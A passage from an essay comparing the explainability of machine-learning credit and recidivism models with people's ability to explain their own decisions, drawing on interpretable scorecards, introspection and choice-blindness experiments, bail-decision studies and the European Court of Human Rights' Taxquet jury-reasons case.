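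A counterfactual doesn't imitate the model, so the first two steps don't apply to it. Rudin objects instead that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, and that a single counterfactual doesn't show how to allow for facts outside the file. COMPAS, for example, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. A judge with a visible table of points would notice this and could adjust for it.

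Models with fewer inputs also give clerks fewer chances to make a mistake. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks get 1 per cent of answers wrong, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5 per cent of forms with five answers.

### A scorecard with five lines

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present a program that learns scorecards from data. They ran it on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, which the American credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. The resulting card estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years:

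| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate is 79 or less | 3 |
| External risk estimate is 70 or less | 3 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts | 2 |
| Months since last credit enquiry: 0 or less | 2 |
| Months since last credit enquiry: −8 or less (a code for missing data) | −4 |

A second table converts the total into a risk. Three points mean 32.0 per cent, five mean 50.0, six mean 59.3, eight mean 75.5 and ten mean 86.8.

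Suppose a homeowner has an external risk estimate of 68 and 15 satisfactory accounts, and a lender made an enquiry about her credit this month. She gets 3 points each for the risk estimate and the accounts, and 2 for the enquiry. Her total is 8, so her risk is 75.5 per cent. If she applies again once the enquiry is a month old and nothing else has changed, she will have 6 points and a risk of 59.3 per cent. She can work out every other counterfactual in the same way, including any that the bank would prefer not to disclose.

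### Why many models fit the same data

Liu and colleagues also publish two cards that estimate whether a breast lesion is malignant. The cards share four of their five lines. The first card's other line subtracts 2 points if the lesion is oval, while the second card's adds 1 point if the patient is 45 or older.

A common measure of accuracy for such models is the *AUC*, which here is the chance that a card gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher risk than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On new patients, the first card scored 0.853 and the second 0.859. But for a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features, the first card gives a risk of 22.8 per cent and the second gives 34.6 per cent.

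The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He also believed that accurate models usually have to be complex. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief, because if very many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

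A simpler model may predict well when the data contain *noise*, meaning outcomes that the data cannot predict. Suppose two borrowers have identical files, but one later loses his job and defaults. No model that uses only the files can be right about both. A complex model can fit such accidents in the training records, but they won't recur among new borrowers, so the extra complexity makes its predictions worse. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts then restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of those models predict nearly as well as the best one, so an even simpler model may also do well.

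This makes a simple, accurate model likely in noisy fields such as lending, but doesn't guarantee one. Simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones, and somebody still has to find the right one. Finding the best short scorecard is computationally very hard, which is one reason analysts used to write such cards by hand or round off the weights of a larger model.

### What simplicity costs on tables of data

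For the FICO loan data, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an additive model, which scores groups of related inputs separately and then combines the scores. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, they report an AUC of 0.806 for this model, compared with 0.800 for both the best neural network and XGBoost, a popular program that adds up many small decision trees. The more explainable model was therefore no less accurate on this data, although *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions.

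Data preparation mattered more than the type of model. The score for logistic regression, a standard simple method, rose from 0.771 to 0.801 when the researchers replaced raw figures with yes-or-no conditions such as "estimate below 71". Chen and colleagues, who include Rudin, had designed the winning model, so they had a strong incentive to tune it well. Even allowing for that, the more complex models showed no clear advantage.

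Rudin's best-known example for predicting reoffending is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is weak evidence that interpretable models can match uninterpretable ones, because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS would probably be interpretable too if its owner published it.

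*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a better comparison, using standard black-box methods on records from Broward County and Kentucky. For six kinds of crime over two years, the best interpretable model and the best black box differed in AUC by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Broward County and 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky. The best interpretable models were mostly sets of curves, one for each input, which take longer to read than a scorecard. Short scorecards did somewhat worse in Kentucky. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used parole data from Georgia and did find trade-offs, with no model best on every criterion.

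Opaque models for tables have improved since then. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network already trained on a vast number of tables, most of them artificial. A bank gives it past loans and a new file, and gets a prediction without training a model itself. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Two of these models had the best average results, with the largest gains where records were few or defaults were rare. This is the strongest recent evidence against Rudin's fourth step in lending, especially for a small bank or a new type of loan.

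Simple models do even worse in general rankings. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods the way chess players are rated, by how often they beat each other. The best method had 1,569 points and the best linear model had 919. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of comparisons, so a lead of 650 means about 98 per cent. The leaders have since moved further ahead. In *TabAbax* (2026), Cheng, Gao and colleagues entered a new model in the same ranking, and it came only eleventh with 1,676 points.

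These ratings count wins regardless of margin, and a plain linear model is a poor representative of interpretable models. For example, it can only change the risk by the same amount for each extra year of age. An *explainable boosting machine* can fit a curve for age and is still readable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), such a model scored 0.8430 and a tabular foundation model scored 0.8440. The boosting machine processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

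In other cases, simpler models are less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with post hoc explanations can be a good combination. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tabular datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression was close to XGBoost, at 0.701 against 0.716. On another, it scored 0.224 against 0.638. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), such gaps can arise because additive models do badly when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

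A bank also cannot look up which simple model to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. The bank has to try several on its own records and measure how much accuracy each loses compared with the complex model. An AUC gap of 0.017 means that in 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, the simple model puts 17 fewer in the right order. Some of those errors would cost the bank money, and others would lead it to refuse loans to reliable people. Where the gap is close to zero, as on the FICO data, the bank cannot use premise 2 of the equal-opacity argument as an excuse, even if it is true, because the bank did not need a complex model.

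### Images, speech and free text

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in image recognition and language. These tasks have little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair is a fixed fact, so better models can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy, and the argument that noise favors simple models has little force. The raw inputs are also meaningless individually, so nobody could write a useful scorecard that gave points for the brightness of each pixel or for each instant of a sound recording.

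Scorecards can handle text if someone first turns it into meaningful columns. Liu and colleagues publish one that detects spam from how often five words or characters appear, including "free" and "remove". But a bank could not judge from word counts whether an applicant's letter gives a good reason for three late payments.

For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head with one example and its throat with another, then add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, and the comparisons determine the answer. However, a neural network still calculates how similar two heads are, so a person can see which heads it matched without knowing what they had in common.

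*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method with the same strength and weakness. It predicts each outcome as a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. Across 55 tables it was 82.88 per cent accurate, within 0.2 per cent of the opaque model it was based on. A loan applicant could learn which past borrowers counted most in her case, but an opaque network calculated how closely they resembled her.

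Even the FICO scorecard has this problem. The homeowner got 6 of her 8 points from her external risk estimate, which Chen and colleagues describe as a consolidated version of other risk markers. The card doesn't show why that estimate is 68. A bank that had a language model read her letters and enter "unstable income" on a scorecard would leave her in the same position. She could easily follow the arithmetic, but not how the model reached the entry that decided her case.

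### Readable weights without good reasons

A scorecard shows how much each factor counts, but not why it should. On the FICO card, a missing enquiry record adds 2 points on one line and subtracts 4 on another, so it lowers the total by 2. Read literally, the card also adds 2 points for someone with no enquiries, because the data code this as −7, which is less than 0. That person gets the same points as someone with an enquiry this month. The pattern may help predict default, but a bank would struggle to defend it to a customer.

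The spam card subtracts points for the word "George", presumably because the genuine emails in the collection were addressed to someone with that name. The weight is accurate for that collection but would be useless in most other offices. Experts can also choose weights without data. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), a panel set the points on CHADS₂, a widely used card for stroke risk, and cards made this way can perform poorly.

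People may not find a simple model easier to understand in practice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy decisions in which interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published an early scorecard for parole that counted it against a prisoner if he was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Every prisoner's score could be explained completely, though the explanation did not justify it. But anyone who read the card could see the line about immigrants and object. An opaque model that had learned the same rule from prison records might have applied it for years before anyone thought to test for it.

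## How well people can explain their own decisions

A parole official in Burgess's day who used no scorecard could still have judged immigrants more harshly without noticing. If a prisoner had asked why he was still in prison, the official might have sincerely answered that the prisoner had shown no remorse. Nobody could have read the official's rule and objected to it, because it was unwritten.

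Premise 3 of the equal-opacity argument is that people cannot give a complete, faithful and understandable account of their decisions. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, since nobody can report what their neurons did. Psychologists have tested whether people can name the main influences on a choice they have just made, which is a more modest ability but matters more to a refused applicant.

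### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

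In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers expected the pair "ocean" and "moon" to make students think of Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the words, but they almost never mentioned them as reasons for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

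People also reported influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film, sometimes with a power saw running in the hall. The noise did not change how they rated the film, yet 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked what caused a choice consider what would plausibly lead to it, rather than retrieving the cause from memory. They usually find the answer among ideas that everyone around them shares. For example, a stocking's weave seems a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table.

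If this is right, someone who never made the choice should be able to explain it equally well. Nisbett tested this with a colleague, Bellows, using the file of a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four points and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence them. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

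| Rating | Participants' reports compared with the real effects | Participants' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of the woman's intelligence, but had almost no idea what had affected the other three ratings. Outsiders did just as well on intelligence (0.98) and just as badly on the rest. An accurate report therefore doesn't prove that someone has looked into their own mind. A rejected candidate may not care how the recruiter arrived at the reason, as long as it is the right one.

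These experiments have weaknesses. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fact, so the exact figures are imprecise. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden cue may also have had only a minor effect, so a student whose mother uses Tide could be right that this mattered more than the word "ocean".

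Critics later objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed the job application experiment, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment fail to identify what introspection is supposed to detect. This objection has some force, because a shopper who praised the weave may have correctly reported what struck her about the last pair without knowing why it struck her.

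### Reasons for a choice they had not made

The stocking experiment shows an influence on the shoppers as a group, but not which of them would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. To catch one person giving a false reason, a researcher has to know for certain that it is false. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do this. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme had continued it.

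The Lund group had begun its own programme a year earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported later raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked very different.

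The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Most people who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. This is an example of *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the decision. In some cases the reason could not have been the real one, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman explained the choice by saying she liked dark hair. Other participants seemed to remember something of their real choice. One said he had picked a woman because she smiled, though the picture he was holding showed the solemn woman he had rejected.

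Raters found the explanations that followed a swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. Someone who has only the explanation to rely on therefore has no good way to tell whether it is true or confabulated.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards made it seem unlikely that people had noticed the swap but been afraid to mention it. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit. The British Psychological Society reported that a check on their motivation made no difference to these rates.

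The group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) lists repeats of the experiment on computer screens and with voices, and one by another team using touch. Researchers have since tried the method on investments and pensions. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the swap when experimenters account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

However, the experiments prove confabulation only in trials where the experimenter swapped the chosen item. A participant who kept the face she chose may have known exactly why she liked it. Johansson and colleagues mention the suspicion that confabulation is the norm even in ordinary cases, but they call this a radical reading of their results. Faces and jam are also matters of taste, with no agreed reasons for choosing one over another, whereas a loan officer has a file and a policy on what to look for.

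### Professionals and their stated reasons

Researchers can check an expert's stated reasons by having her judge many cases, calculating how strongly each factor predicts her judgments, and comparing the result with the weights she says she uses. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies, mostly of stockbrokers assessing shares and clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality tests. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. But almost all of them also found some agreement between the stated and calculated weights, which impressed Nisbett and Wilson because they had found so little accuracy anywhere else.

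Nisbett and Wilson attributed some experts' accurate accounts of their own decisions to training. A clinical psychologist learns from textbooks that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so she can report that this score influenced her without observing her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson expected the same of university admissions staff and car mechanics. In their view, people describe their reasons accurately when their profession has clear rules about what should count, and especially when others regularly tell them whether they are following those rules.

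This suggests that a doctor will be more reliable about how her judgment was affected by the symptoms she was taught to look for than by the patient she saw just before. A recruiter should be better at explaining why a candidate seemed clever than why he liked her, although the participants in the job application experiment were not professional recruiters. The loan officer is probably right that missed payments counted against the applicant, but he is much less likely to know whether her clothes did. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that well-dressed applicants have a better chance than dishevelled ones with a human credit checker.

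They also doubt judges' accounts of their own reasons, citing a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. That finding alone doesn't show that judges misreport their reasons. Showing this would require comparing their written reasons with what influenced their decisions.

### What predicts a bail decision

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to such a comparison in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, a study of bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After hearing from both sides, a magistrate recommends either a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying in advance, or a secured bond, which requires payment. The data covered 22,361 cases heard by 21 magistrates from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases.

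The researchers, who include Rudin, wanted to know whether a few simple rules could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They used *decision trees*, series of yes-or-no questions (such as whether the defendant is under 25) that end in a verdict. Because of the Rashomon effect, they generated every good tree for each magistrate, not just the best one. They set aside the cases that all of a magistrate's trees got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up about 18 per cent of the total, and between 2 and 33 per cent for individual magistrates.

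Finally, they fitted one tree, at most five questions deep, to each magistrate's remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions. A 2001 study of British bail decisions, which Manchanda and colleagues cite, also found that a few cues in a fixed order were enough to model the courts' decisions.

The magistrates did not all seem to follow the same rules. The defendant's age was important in predicting the decisions of all 21, and the number of earlier warrants in predicting those of 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important predictors for 12 magistrates. Decision trees built for one magistrate usually predicted another's decisions badly. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 predicted different decisions for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. In pairs of similar cases, most magistrates decided both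 the same way 60 to 80 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates reached the same decision only about 55 per cent of the time.

The 85 per cent figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no good tree could predict. The best tree for Judge 4 was right 66 per cent of the time before the removal, and a new tree was right about 92 per cent of the time after it. The 55 per cent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of outcomes in the cases compared. Manchanda and colleagues call it close to random guessing, but two magistrates who each refused 82.5 per cent of defendants at random would agree about 71 per cent of the time.

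The best evidence about stated reasons comes from the cases the researchers set aside. They read the hearing records for 100 of these and found an explanation for each. Someone had ticked the wrong box, the magistrate knew about events in another county, or the hearing had revealed details missing from the database. For instance, two charges of family assault looked alike in the data. One defendant, who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, got a personal bond. The other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, did not.

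In such cases, the magistrate's written reason contains information that is missing from a statistical model. But the researchers had no way to check that the written reasons were the real ones. A magistrate who simply disliked a defendant could also have found a reason in the file to write down, and might have believed it was the real one.

Manchanda and colleagues did not check whether the written reasons in ordinary cases matched the factors in the trees, so their study doesn't show how well these magistrates know what drives their decisions. A tree can't show what drives those decisions either because, like the imitations of black boxes that Rudin criticised, it may predict a magistrate's decisions well by using race when he is responding to something correlated with it.

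### From "often mistaken" to "never more transparent"

Zerilli and colleagues use the psychological evidence to argue that people are often mistaken about their real motives, and that their skill at inventing reasons afterwards hides this. They conclude that human decisions are no more transparent than those of algorithms.

Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks. He distinguishes what caused a decision from whether it was correct. He thinks people confuse the two because they assume that someone who justifies her choice is also reporting its cause.

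Besides choice blindness, Buckner cites patients who have had the connection between the two halves of their brain cut, often to reduce seizures. An experimenter can show only the right half an instruction to get up and walk. The patient gets up, but the left half, which controls most speech, has not received the instruction. When asked why he got up, the patient may say he wanted a Coke from the kitchen. Buckner concludes that neural networks have no fundamental problem with interpretability that human minds don't share, but he allows that there may still be good reasons to demand more of machines.

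Peters (2022) objects to this argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. The experiments show that people are often mistaken about their reasons, but it doesn't follow that human decisions are never more transparent than machine decisions. This reading is a little harsh on Zerilli and colleagues, who could deny that human decisions are generally more transparent and still accept some exceptions.

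If people in a certain job can usually say what influenced their decisions, a company that automates the job can't use the equal-opacity argument, which excuses an unexplained decision on the grounds that people could not have explained it either. Nisbett and Wilson's results include cases in which people could say what influenced them, among them ratings of intelligence and, to a lesser degree, the judgments of trained professionals.

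### Stating a reason as a commitment

Peters's main objection is that a stated reason does more than describe the past. It also commits the speaker to acting in a certain way later, an effect that philosophers call *mindshaping*. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone who gives a reason for a decision takes on a commitment to think and act as a person with that reason would.
2. Other people hold her to it, and criticise her if her later decisions don't fit.
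3. To keep the commitment and avoid the criticism, she adjusts her conduct, so that the reason starts to influence what she decides.
4. The reason therefore becomes a better guide to her later decisions, even if it was false when she first gave it.

Peters gives the example of a recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience. If she soon makes other decisions that conflict with this reason, her colleagues will accuse her of being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that experience sometimes matters to her and sometimes doesn't. Peters thinks this reaction would make no sense if giving a reason were only a report. He adds that such accusations are fairly rare, which suggests to him that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give.

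A program such as LIME produces explanations that have no effect on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that wrongly cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who gave the same false reason could start deciding by age, which would make the reason true of later decisions. Programmers could force the model to follow its explanations, but Peters replies, much as Rudin would, that nobody would then need the complex model.

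Peters also defends some of the reasoning that people can't put into words. An experienced doctor may no longer remember why a certain pattern worries her, but she may have learned it from explicit rules that her profession had examined and accepted. A neural network finds its patterns in data, usually without anyone approving them. Peters concedes that people absorb stereotypes in the same way, so the defense applies only where training has instilled good rules and kept out bad ones.

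His argument leads to a warning about machines that give human-sounding reasons. People trust a doctor's explanation partly because they expect her to stand by it, and they may extend this trust to a program that cannot stand by its explanations. In an experiment that Buckner describes, observers preferred a game-playing program that gave reasons modelled on those of human players to one that displayed the confidence values behind its moves, although the values were closer to the real cause.

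### What the follow-up experiments support

Choice blindness seems to be a problem for Peters because the participants did not stick even to the choice they had just made. He replies that they gave reasons only for the face the experimenter handed them, not for their original choice, so the proper test is whether they stuck to that face.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), participants chose between the same faces again. Those who had missed a swap tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally preferred. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on political opinions. In the first, 140 people stated their views, and the researchers then misled some of them about their answers. Many defended the opposite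 of their real opinion. According to Peters, the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the false answer. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) also identifies confabulated reasoning as an important part of such changes.

These results support the idea that giving a reason can change what a person does next. They don't establish Peters's account, though, because the participants were judging the same faces and policies as before. On his account, someone who says she chose a woman for her dark hair should also favour dark hair in new pairs. Likewise, a loan officer who cites missed payments has to apply that reason to new applicants.

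The experiments also did not depend on anyone criticising participants for inconsistency. People may have changed their preferences simply because they believed they had already expressed the new ones. The second step of Peters's argument therefore rests mostly on everyday experience of how people react to broken commitments.

Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Researchers have since found that language models' stated reasons help observers predict the models' answers, but they did not compare the models with people.

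### One decision, and decisions nobody checks

Peters's argument concerns later decisions, so it offers little to someone affected by only one. Suppose the loan officer refused the applicant because of her accent but sincerely believes he did so because of her missed payments. If he holds himself to that reason, he will treat later applicants more fairly, but the refusal was still discriminatory and the explanation she received was still false.

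His later consistency could even make her complaint harder to prove. An investigator who examined his decisions from the following year would find that missed payments predicted them well, and might conclude that he had told her the truth. Peters is clear that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision, but someone who appeals needs to know that cause.

The second difficulty is that people can enforce a commitment only if they know about it and see what happens afterwards. Each applicant sees only her own refusal. A colleague who hears the officer's reasons every day might notice that he overlooks missed payments when the applicant went to his old school, but an officer who works alone could do this unnoticed for years. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where others regularly check decisions, and names medicine and the courts as likely examples.

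A court setting may not be enough to make officials follow their stated reasons. Magistrates in Harris County had to record their reasons, yet most of them decided similar cases differently in a fifth to two-fifths of comparisons. This is weak evidence against Peters, because "similar" cases can differ in ways that the data don't show, as the two assaults did. But it does undermine his inference from the rarity of criticism. To find the differences, researchers had to compare thousands of cases, using records made public by the settlement of a lawsuit over the county's bail system. Where nobody makes such comparisons, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that officials follow their stated reasons.

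A bank could also make the missing commitment on its model's behalf. If it tells applicants that missed payments decide their cases, its engineers can test whether this is true and change the model if it isn't. Peters compares a single person with a single system and doesn't consider a system together with the people who maintain it. If a bank tests its model but never reviews its loan officers, the model's stated reasons could become more reliable than the officers'.

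### How far people and machines fail alike

A person explaining her own decision is most like a program explaining someone else's model. In Nisbett and Wilson's account, people work out their reasons much as an outside observer would, from what they know about the situation and what usually causes such decisions. LIME also works from the outside, by observing what the network does. Either can produce a convincing but wrong explanation, and the applicant can't tell from the wording whether the one she received is right.

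People and attribution programs make different kinds of mistakes when explaining decisions. People leave out influences that sound implausible or shameful, such as the order of the files or an applicant's looks, and they tend to leave out the same ones as those around them. If the postcode is among a model's inputs, an attribution program can report its influence as readily as that of income, although the result may depend on the baseline and other settings.

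It is also easier to check what influenced the network's decision than the loan officer's. The bank can give the network the same file again with one missed payment instead of three, and the first version won't affect the result, whereas the loan officer would remember it. Researchers can send slightly different files to large numbers of officers to find out what influences them on average, but this doesn't reveal what influenced a particular officer's decision.

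Premise 3 is therefore true of complete accounts, and the experiments give good reason to doubt many partial ones too. But the experiments don't show that people and machines are equally opaque. A trained official whose colleagues review her work may well give better reasons than a program that explains an opaque model. A bank, however, could probably learn more about what caused a single loan decision if a simple credit model had made it than if an officer working alone had.

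## Which explanations are asked of people and of machines

In the European Union, the GDPR gives someone a right to an explanation if a model refuses her a loan, but not if a loan officer refuses her on his own judgment. American credit law requires lenders to give the same kind of reasons in both cases. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) points out that recruiters do not have to explain every decision, but some US states now require companies that hire by algorithm to explain the process.

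Only some laws therefore contain a double standard. But people also expect much more explanation from some people than from others, even when the decision is the same. The clearest examples come from criminal courts.

### A verdict of four answers

In October 2003, Richard Taxquet and seven others went on trial in Liège, Belgium, for the 1991 murder of a leading politician and the attempted murder of his partner. After more than two months, the presiding judge gave the jury 32 questions, including four about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

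Before a Belgian jury began to deliberate, its foreman read out an instruction that also hung in large type on the wall. Under this instruction, jurors did not have to account for how they had reached their verdict, and only one question mattered: "Are you inwardly convinced?" The Belgian constitution requires all judgments to contain reasons, but the country's Court of Cassation held that this did not oblige a jury to give any. A jury could therefore convict someone of murder without explaining why, although a professional judge had to give reasons even for a theft conviction.

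Taxquet complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In January 2009, seven of its judges ruled in his favour and called for the jury's precise reasons for each answer. Belgium then asked for a hearing before a larger panel, the Grand Chamber, and the British, Irish and French governments joined in to defend their own systems. The Grand Chamber's final judgment, *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict.

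Taxquet won again because he could not understand the verdict against him. The jury was asked the same questions about him as about the other defendants, and the questions mentioned no specific facts. He could not tell what part the jurors thought he had played, why they considered the attempted murder premeditated, or whether they had relied on an anonymous informer whom nobody had examined in court.

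The judges contrasted his case with an earlier French one, in which the jury had answered 768 questions. The judges considered those questions precise enough to make up for the missing reasons. The answers to such questions show which facts the jurors accepted, but not why they believed one witness and doubted another. The court asked for much less than a complete account, even for a man facing 20 years in prison.

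### The same decision in Madrid and Dublin

Ten European countries had traditional juries at the time, in which professional judges take no part in deciding guilt. According to the judgment's survey of national laws, these juries gave reasons only in Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva. Belgium changed its law while the case was pending, and its courts have had to state the main reasons for a verdict since January 2010.

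A Spanish jury lists the facts it considers established and those it does not. It then declares the accused guilty or not guilty and briefly states which evidence it relied on and why it accepted or rejected particular facts. It also keeps a record of its discussions, leaving out any identifying details that would breach the secrecy of those discussions.

The Irish government told the court that requiring reasons would change the essence of the Irish jury. It argued that the absence of reasons is linked to the secrecy of deliberations, which lets jurors speak frankly. It added that an Irish judge sums up the evidence and explains the law in open court, so the framework for the verdict is known. The summing-up may make written reasons less necessary, but the Spanish rule shows that jurors can give short reasons and still keep their deliberations secret.

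A jury in Madrid must give reasons for a murder conviction, but a jury in Dublin need not. Differences in risk or expertise cannot explain this, because the conviction is equally serious in both cities and ordinary citizens decide it in both. The European Court of Human Rights attributed the variety of juries to each country's history, tradition and legal culture, and declined to standardise them. Customs can also change quickly. Geneva accepted yes-or-no answers from jurors until 1991, when Switzerland's Federal Court ruled that they were not enough, although jurors' insight into their own reasoning had not improved.

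Requiring reasons from a jury raises the same problem as requiring them from a neural network: the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. Norway's Supreme Court has told judges to explain a jury's verdict themselves in exceptional cases, without the jurors' help. In a separate opinion in the Taxquet case, Judge Jebens questioned such explanations because the judges who write them did not take part in the deliberations. Like LIME, these judges explain a decision from the outside after it has been made, but they cannot rerun the jury on altered evidence as LIME reruns a model on altered inputs.

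### What takes the place of reasons

Professional judges have to give written reasons. According to the European Court of Human Rights, these reasons show the parties that the judge has heard them, which makes the decision easier to accept, and oblige the judge to rely on objective arguments. The judge must address the essential issues but need not answer every argument in detail. Officials often have a similar but lighter duty. For example, when an American federal agency denies a written application, it must usually include a brief statement of the grounds.

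Even a judge who gives written reasons may explain little about the point that decided the case. She may write that she believed one witness because he was calm and consistent, but nobody can check from the judgment whether his calmness is what convinced her. Appeal courts tend to accept such findings because, unlike them, she saw the witness testify. Private employers can usually reject an applicant without giving any reason.

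Where people have to give few or no reasons for a decision, other safeguards often take the place of reasons. In a jury trial, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, and twelve people have to discuss the case, which makes it harder for one person's prejudice to decide it. Many systems also allow an appeal, though Belgium offered Taxquet one only on points of law. Belgium's professional judges could send a case to a new jury if they all thought the first jury had made a serious mistake, but they had done so only three times.

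The safeguards can be minimal. In *Lhermitte*, a later Belgian case that Lexploria summarises, a jury had again answered yes to questions about guilt and premeditation, and the accused received a life sentence. In 2015, a Chamber of the Strasbourg court found no violation because it thought she could understand her conviction from the questions, the judgment on her sentence and the Court of Cassation's later ruling, taken together.

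Training and selection give people some of the reassurance about doctors and judges that an explanation would. Young suggests that people may not expect a judge to reveal how she decides, because her long and competitive career implies that her method is sound. Young adds that a good record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way.

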